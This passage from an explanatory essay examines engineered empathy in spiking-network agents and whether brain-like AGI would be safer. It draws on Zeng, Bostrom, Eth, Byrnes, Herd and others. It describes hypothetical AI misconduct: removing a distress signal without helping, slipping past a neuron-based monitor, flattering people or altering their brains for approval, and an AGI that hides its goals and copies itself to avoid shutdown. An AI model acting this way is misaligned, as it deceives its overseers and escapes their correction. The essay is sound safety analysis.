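| Deceptive, no defence | 124 | 63 | 4 | 60.9 |
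| Deceptive, with defence | 12 | 0 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12.0 |

Without a defence, a third of the helper's rescues were responses to false alarms, and the helper finished its own task in only four trials. The defence adds a form of cognitive empathy, in which the helper checks whether the companion's surroundings resemble those where it has been in distress itself. The group had already used spiking networks for similar reasoning. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* describes an agent that notices when another agent has a false belief about its surroundings and steps in before the other agent comes to harm.

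The defence eliminated the false alarms, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the deception was easy to detect. The check could also lead an agent to dismiss real suffering. A robot whose only experience of harm came from collisions might see someone having a heart attack in an empty room and conclude that nothing there could hurt them.

Selfish partners can exploit an empathic agent without deceiving it. In Albarracin and colleagues' game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual betrayal gives each 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent gives its partner's points the same weight as its own (λ = 0.5) and considers one round at a time. Against a partner who betrays it, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and betraying is worth 1, so it keeps cooperating and gets no points. Albarracin and colleagues found this kind of systematic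 exploitation when one player was much more empathic than the other.

Empathy can also favour relatives and members of one's own group, a problem that Zhao and colleagues note but leave to later research. Their method could introduce a less familiar bias, because each agent learns what distress looks like from its own body. The Nao robot responded to joint signals from another robot of the same model. Without further training, such a robot might empathise more readily with other machines than with people.

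Finally, an agent could remove the signal without relieving the suffering. Wyrick points out that people overwhelmed by another's pain sometimes act to reduce their own discomfort instead of helping. *Social drives 1*, which recommends reverse-engineering human social instincts as a possible aid to AGI safety, is subtitled "from compassion to dehumanization". In Zhao and colleagues' model, the agent gets the reward when the emotion neurons stop firing. An agent with more freedom could earn it by painting its companion green, pushing it out of sight or turning away. The rescue test allows none of these actions. In the 3-by-3 snowdrift test, an agent could move away from the others, but the results don't show whether any did so to avoid their distress.

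Continued learning could also cause problems, because the rule that links perception to emotion in this model only strengthens connections. A robot that got hurt several times near a red door might start treating red doors as signs of distress and have no way to unlearn the association.

Zeng and colleagues' broader plan leaves such failures to external oversight. Engineered empathy makes that oversight easier because designers already know which neurons represent distress and don't need to search for them with probes. A monitor could raise an alarm if a companion turned red and those neurons didn't fire. This would catch an agent that had suppressed its own response, but not one that had painted its companion green.

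### Whether artificial pain could matter morally

If agents can feel artificial pain, developers who use it to teach kindness are causing suffering. Whether agents can feel it depends partly on disputed questions about consciousness.

Functionalists think experience depends on computation, so the same program would have the same experiences on a GPU and on a neuromorphic chip. They needn't conclude that the 2022 agent suffers, since it has only 130 neurons and its pain is just a check on whether an error exceeds zero. Suffering would be harder to rule out in a much more complex system.

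Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that, on this theory, even human-level AI would not be conscious if it ran on a conventional digital computer. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. But *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious. An analog chip whose neurons are physical circuits would therefore be a more serious candidate for consciousness than SpiNNaker2, which simulates neurons on ordinary processor cores.

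Zeng and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. If it deserved them, overseers would need a moral justification for copying, resetting or deleting it, and for any test that caused it pain.

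## Whether a brain-like design would be safer or more dangerous

Researchers disagree about whether a general AI that copied the brain's organisation would be safer than other kinds. The dispute is about how such a system would learn and what would motivate it, so the system would not have to use spikes or special chips. Some of these researchers still call such designs "neuromorphic".

### Why a partial copy might be the worst option

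The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known case against brain-like AI in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, restates it by comparing three ways to build AGI:

- De novo AGI, in which programmers work out the algorithms themselves.
- Neuromorphic AGI, in which researchers study the brain and borrow some key features of its architecture.
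- Whole brain emulation, in which they scan a particular person's brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer.

Bostrom considered neuromorphic AGI more dangerous than either AI built from first principles or a brain emulation. It would be messier than AI built from first principles, so developers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. An emulation might be messier still, but it would inherit compassion and other values from the person it copied, to the extent that this person had them. A partial copy of the brain could lack both the cleaner design and the inherited values. For example, a household robot with the brain's ability to learn but none of its compassion might come to understand a family very well without caring what happened to them.

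Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, the sum of a line that falls as alignment gets harder and a curve that rises as the design inherits more human values. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the argument. Let similarity s run from 0 to 1, and let the ease of alignment be 1 − s. Inherited values add 1.5 × s⁴ if they emerge only when the copy is nearly complete, or 1.5 × s² if they emerge earlier.

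| Similarity to the brain | Ease of alignment | Total safety, values come late | Total safety, values come early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If values appear only late in the copying, a half-copy is by far the worst choice in the table. If they appear early, safety drops only slightly at first, and a three-quarters copy is already safer than no copy. Safety therefore depends heavily on how much of the brain someone has to copy before the copy is kind.

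Bostrom also worried that people who set out to emulate a brain might produce a partial copy first, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. Eth hopes to avoid this with nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living synapses. He argues that an emulation would need these detailed measurements, while neuromorphic AGI mainly needs a conceptual understanding of the brain. But he expects the probes to advance neuroscience in general, which would help anyone trying to build a partial copy.

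Even a full emulation might not be safe. *Superintelligence 27* points out that copying someone's values might take a more accurate model than copying their ability to do a job, and that people are often not very nice. Eth replies that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. He adds that the world already contains billions of beings with human-level intelligence, and none has taken it over.

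The first half of Bostrom's argument has weakened since 2014, because the leading AI systems don't have the clean design it assumes. Developers choose a transformer's architecture and training data, but training sets its billions of weights. If every option is messy, then every option is hard to align, and copying the brain makes alignment only a little harder.

The second half may have become stronger. Language models learn by imitating enormous amounts of human writing, and pick up much of people's common sense about what an instruction means. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that a brain-like AGI would not get this benefit, because it would learn mainly from rewards. An AI told to remove the memory leaks from a program could technically succeed by deleting all the code. Byrnes thinks language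 models usually avoid such mistakes because they imitate people, and that developers can't rely on an AI that searches for whatever earns a reward to do the same. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, since developers also use rewards to train language models. Still, a partial copy of the brain would now compete with systems that are about as messy but have already learned a good deal from people.

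### Human psychology as a guide

In 2017, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly took a more hopeful view of brain-like AI. They argued that attributing human motives to an AI is appropriate, and even crucial, if the AI imitates the essential computations of human thought. This is usually a mistake with other software, such as chess programs, which don't have feelings about losing. Developers of a brain-like AI could draw on what psychologists know about loneliness or the effects of power, and expect some of it to apply.

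They also suggested that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing intelligence, and that developers could build friendliness on the same drives. For example, a baby that enjoys company might spend more time around people who are talking, and so hear more language and get more help. If a capable AI needed a similar drive, its developers would have to include part of what makes people kind. Values would then come early, as in the last column of the table, and Bostrom's dip would be shallow.

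Herd, who also described the alignment stability problem, no longer thinks this approach is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. One reason is that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them. The other is that people behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI's situation would be very different.

He points out that people have committed terrible acts such as slavery and genocide, which he thinks neither psychopathy nor false beliefs alone can explain. Some of the instigators are psychopaths, but many participants have ordinary social instincts. They persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human, or they go along because their families would suffer if they refused.

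Some of these pressures might not affect an AI, which would have no family to protect and perhaps no peers to please. But it might also lack the pressures that keep people honest, such as having a reputation to lose and needing their neighbours' help in the future.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Whether anyone could give an AI social instincts depends on where those instincts come from. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't.

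The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless, such as twitches, but they become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem makes up the rest and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which do specific jobs.

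Some of these circuits act on their own. When a dark shape expands overhead, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes it run, because the shape is often a bird of prey. Other circuits train the Learning Subsystem, chiefly by sending it rewards. A person and a squirrel have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. (Byrnes calls this example oversimplified.)

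The mouse example also shows why the brain processes sights twice, once in each subsystem. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, so it can't wire those neurons to an escape circuit. It has to encode a separate, cruder detector instead. The same problem applies to kindness, because the genome also can't specify which neurons will represent a friend's disappointment.

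Byrnes argues that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system. As evidence, he cites the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and other learning regions and takes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. These figures fit his account but don't show that the learning regions start out blank. As Byrnes acknowledges, most evolutionary psychologists think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex itself. If they are right, an AI with only the cortex's learning algorithm would lack even more of human nature than he expects.

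### How a thought acquires value

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, popularity or cake shops, so people need some way to become motivated by such things. In Byrnes's account, they do so through a form of reinforcement learning:

1. The Learning Subsystem produces a thought, such as a plan to buy a cake.
2. It predicts from experience how rewarding the plan will be.
3. If the prediction is good enough, the person carries out the plan. Otherwise another thought replaces it.
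4. When the person eats the cake, the Steering Subsystem recognises the taste of energy-rich food and sends a reward.
5. The brain compares the reward with its prediction and corrects the value of the thoughts involved.

A standard learning rule shows how value spreads backward from the reward. After each thought, its value V moves halfway toward the reward r plus the value of the next thought:

V ← V + ½ (r + V_next − V)

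Suppose buying a cake leads to eating it, and only eating brings a reward, which is 1. The values then change as follows:

| Cakes eaten | Value of eating a cake | Value of buying a cake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Eating the first cake makes the idea of eating cake attractive, but not the idea of buying it, because the person didn't yet value eating cake when they were in the shop. By the third cake, the idea of buying one is appealing in itself, even though no circuit in the brainstem represents shops.

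Byrnes believes that all human motives grow out of innate drives in this way, including friendship and a sense of justice. In his 2026 revision, he notes that MuZero, a program that learns games, would make random moves forever if programmers set its reward to zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found different small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression. Byrnes expects humans to have similar groups, which is plausible but falls far short of explaining a sense of justice.

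This model does not require spikes. Byrnes counts an AI as brain-like if it thinks well for the same underlying reasons that people do, whether its designers copied the brain or rediscovered its methods. He expects ordinary silicon chips to be enough to run such an AI. He has even suggested that the algorithms behind human intelligence may be a poor fit for spiking neurons, and that evolution used these neurons because biology had no alternative.

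He also thinks the choice of reward matters far more for safety than how a network learns from it. That seems right about what an AI ends up wanting, but as the comparison of training methods showed, a broadcast reward under a local rule also strengthens connections that had nothing to do with the rewarded behaviour. Two systems that learn from the same reward by different methods could therefore develop somewhat different motives.

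### Which drives a general AI needs

Developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function, which would do the job of the innate drives. Byrnes sorts the drives they could include into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Present in people | Expected in AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Only if developers learn how they work and decide to add them |
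| Drives no animal has | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Byrnes puts social instincts in the middle row because high-functioning sociopaths can master language, science and elaborate plans. They can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but aren't motivated by the answers. If an AI could do everything such a person can, he writes, people would call it AGI without hesitation. He adds that people with autism or schizophrenia also have general intelligence, though their social drives differ from most people's.

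This view is closer to that of Jilk and his colleagues than it seems. Byrnes thinks an AGI may well need an innate tendency to notice human activity and speech, because with curiosity alone it might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds. He also says the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than objects. Intelligence could therefore require an interest in people but not kindness, and a drive to seek out company would not by itself make an AI friendly.

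Byrnes expects that if kindness is optional, developers will leave it out at first, because they don't know how the brain produces it and easier rewards would work well for a while. Suppose a company wants an AI to make money, so it rewards the AI for increasing a bank balance. Early versions might find better investments, but a more capable one might borrow heavily or hack into the bank.

Developers would normally handle this by switching the AI off, changing the reward and trying again. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it explains why so much research on reward learning goes well today. He expects the loop to fail once an AI can plan around its programmers. An AI that wants to increase the balance would foresee being switched off and plan to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it wants and copying itself to other computers.

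Nobody has built an AGI of this kind, so the prediction rests on an argument about what skilful planning involves. The argument applies to goals about the more distant future. An AI could also have other preferences, such as a dislike of lying that doesn't depend on the consequences. Byrnes notes that people have both kinds of preference and still invent things and run economies. He therefore doesn't think a capable AI has to be ruthless, but he says nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right mixture.

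### Hawkins's goalless cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex to build intelligent machines, also divides the brain into two parts but draws the opposite conclusion. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, as Byrnes describes it, he argues that the cortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values", and so is no more dangerous than a map. In his view, greed and the will to survive come from the older parts of the brain, and he wants to copy the cortex without them.

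Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would be harmless, but he argues that nobody plans to stop there, because an AGI that does anything useful on its own will need some source of motivation. Its safety then depends on how developers design that source, which Hawkins says little about. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the cortex and describes it as dreaming of a better future while an "ignorant brute" of an old brain threatens to ruin everything, but a model with no goals couldn't hope for a better future.

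Hawkins's position is stronger if people only want answers. A system that predicts how a protein will fold or interprets a patient's scan can be very useful without having goals. Language models began as predictors of text, which is fairly close to his map on a table. Developers then trained them to pursue tasks because customers wanted the work done for them. A company with a safe artificial cortex would probably be tempted to do the same, so the cortex's initial harmlessness would offer little lasting protection.

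### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, also revised in 2026, Byrnes describes two ways to design the motivation system. For a "controlled AGI", developers decide what it should want, such as to design a solar cell without harmful side effects, and use rewards and other tools to produce exactly that motive. For a "social-instinct AGI", they copy the drives that lead people to behave kindly and let the AI form its own goals. Developers would base their confidence in a controlled AGI on knowing its goals, and their confidence in a social-instinct AGI on knowing how its goals arose.

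| | Controlled AGI | Social-instinct AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What developers specify | The goal | The innate drives |
| Existing example in nature | None | People, some of the time |
| Main technical obstacle | Installing one precise motive and no others | Working out how the drives operate |
| Likely effect of competition | Firms relax controls that slow the AI down | Firms replace generous drives with selfish ones |

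Byrnes recommends research on both control and social instincts. Developers could use control methods while testing a social-instinct AGI, and they could add social instincts to a controlled AGI to protect against strange behaviour. He is more hopeful about social instincts, partly because humans show that the approach can work at least sometimes.

A controlled AGI would be easier to build if people could read its motives directly. Byrnes supports research on this but warns against relying on it. A brain-like AGI's picture of the world would contain millions of unlabelled entries, and understanding just one could take careful study. Some might be impossible to describe, like the many small habits that make a good salesperson charming. The entries would also keep changing as the AGI learned. Its developers could repeatedly pause it for inspection, but a less careful competitor would then get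 ahead. Byrnes thinks these problems would remain even if, as some people argue, such an AGI would be easier to read than a language model.

Developers who copy human drives need not copy all of them. Byrnes would leave out the lust for power, teenage rebellion and pleasure in other people's misfortunes. He thinks this pleasure and compassion come from separate circuits, so developers might be able to weaken the first and strengthen the second. But he expects side effects, and says that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

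### Writing down a social instinct

To copy a drive, someone has to say exactly what triggers it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four social rewards that he considers especially important:

| | Toward friends | Toward enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about how they feel | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer |
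| When they are thinking about me | Approval: it feels good when they like me | Provocation: it feels good to upset them |

He would give an AGI only the two rewards in the middle column, and even these could go wrong. An AGI with only the sympathy reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. The approval reward counteracts this, because people who want others to think well of them learn to respect others' wishes and take pride in being decent. But an AGI that cared too much about approval might flatter people or alter their brains so that they adored it.

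Byrnes argues that there should be a useful strength for a sympathy reward, somewhere between too weak to matter and so strong that it overrides every other motive. He immediately concedes that this doesn't help much, since nobody knows what that strength is.

Developers would also have to connect these rewards to what the AGI learns, which Byrnes divides into three parts. First, the AGI needs concepts of human emotions that the reward code can identify from outside. Second, it has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people, and third, the right thoughts must then produce the right reward.

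Zeng's group avoided most of this by giving their decision network a single number for distress, but an AGI would have to recognise sadness in a letter or a long silence. Byrnes leans toward letting the AGI watch many videos of people, then searching its network for the concepts it has formed and labelling them. The plan therefore depends on the same kind of interpretability research that he warns against relying on, although developers would need to find perhaps a few dozen concepts rather than understand millions.

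They would also have to decide whom the AGI cares about. In people, faces and voices seem to trigger social feelings, though some cases, such as flies, are unclear. An AGI with too narrow a trigger might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, while one with too broad a trigger might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Another difficulty is that the AGI keeps learning. Suppose its developers label examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and use them to shape its reactions. If they keep adding labels forever, the AGI will eventually meet new situations where the labels don't match what the developers intended, and it will learn to satisfy the labels instead. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. This dilemma is closely related to the alignment stability problem, and Byrnes finds both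 choices hard to accept. He leans toward continuing to update, largely because people already live with continual updates.

NeuroAI for AI Safety, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes several ways neuroscience could make AI safer. They include modelling how the senses cope with misleading inputs, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and working out the brain's loss functions, the goals its learning serves. Most of the proposals could help conventional AI too. The work on loss functions bears most directly on Byrnes's question, because the drives in his Steering Subsystem are goals of this kind.

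Interest in that line of research has grown since. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, credits Byrnes with new insight into how the brain trains itself. It is by a researcher who suggested in 2016 that evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own cost functions. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes calls for a field of "reward function design", arguing that researchers have put much more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what the rewards should be. He plans to study personality differences next. If some people are more honest or respectful because particular drives are stronger in them, those differences could show designers how strong to make those drives in an AI.

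All of this work is at an early stage, and developers could finish a brain-like learning system before anyone understands the drives that should steer it. That would be the wrong order, because it would produce Bostrom's partial copy.

### Whether human-level trustworthiness would be enough

If developers managed to copy human social instincts, their AI would be about as trustworthy as a person, which might or might not be good enough. In 2025 the computer scientist Ali Minai argued for "bounded alignment". He thinks expectations about AGI's safety should draw on the only general intelligence that exists, that of humans and other animals. People don't expect perfect obedience from each other, and on this view they shouldn't expect it from an AGI.

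Byrnes offers a related argument for trying to give AGI human-like motives. If people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI should be able to as well. If people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. This makes human-like motives a reasonable place to start, but the argument depends heavily on the AGI being similar enough to people.

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes says we won't be able to use the simplest safety argument, which is that the AGI will behave as people do because it resembles a person in every respect. An AGI might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain, and it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its copied instincts will also be incomplete. He suggests we might realistically hope to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 percent of human social behaviour. On Eth's curve,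 that would mean values came early. It would also leave a fifth of the behaviour unexplained, and that fifth might include whatever stops a frustrated person from doing something terrible.

Upbringing can't replace social instincts, because affection affects a child only through drives the child already has. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results. Jilk and his colleagues understood this, and proposed giving an AGI a family only after it had social instincts. Byrnes thinks that might work but doubts it is practical. He estimates that a computer might simulate a brain at 1,000 times its normal speed, which would fit 20 years of experience into about a week. If the AGI also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, those hours would take 30 weeks. A competitor who skipped them could finish many training runs in the same time.

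The effects of good early training might also fade. Parents have much more influence over children at home than over adults who have lived in another city for years. An AGI that keeps learning would likewise adapt to the world it ends up in. Byrnes therefore expects its innate drives to matter more in the long run than its early training, except when early experiences lead it to take irreversible actions or change its own code.

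The difference in power is the hardest part of the comparison. Much human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, and an AGI far more capable than people could be sure of escaping detection. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. But he feels the same way about lies that nobody would mind, and he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest, and that such pride could persist in an AGI much more powerful than people, but only if developers set up its drives in a particular way.

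This is one man's account of his own motives, and Herd gives counterexamples. People who took part in atrocities often kept a good opinion of themselves by changing what they believed about their victims. An AGI that was proud of its decency might do the same.

The danger depends on how many copies of an AI are running, as well as on how powerful it is. Suppose that one person in a hundred would steal from an employer if certain of getting away with it. A company with 100 employees can expect about one thief and will probably survive. If it instead runs 100 copies of one AI that has a 1 percent chance of being a thief, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them steals and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The expected number of thieves is one in both cases, but only the copies could empty every account on the same day. Human institutions can tolerate individual failings because people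 fail in different ways and others can step in. Bounded alignment therefore seems a sensible standard for a single household robot, but much less adequate for an AI that runs in thousands of identical copies.

Byrnes currently favours a design that relies less on the AGI's character. The AGI would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that hates being confused, takes pride in explaining things honestly, and advises people about the risks of more powerful AI without acting on its own. He thinks an innate dislike of confusion could grow into this kind of pride, as he believes it did in him. An adviser would need good values less urgently than an AGI that ran things itself, but it could still mislead people if it turned out to be dishonest, and people could ignore its honest advice. Byrnes expects the plan to fail, but he prefers it because the alternatives he has considered look worse.
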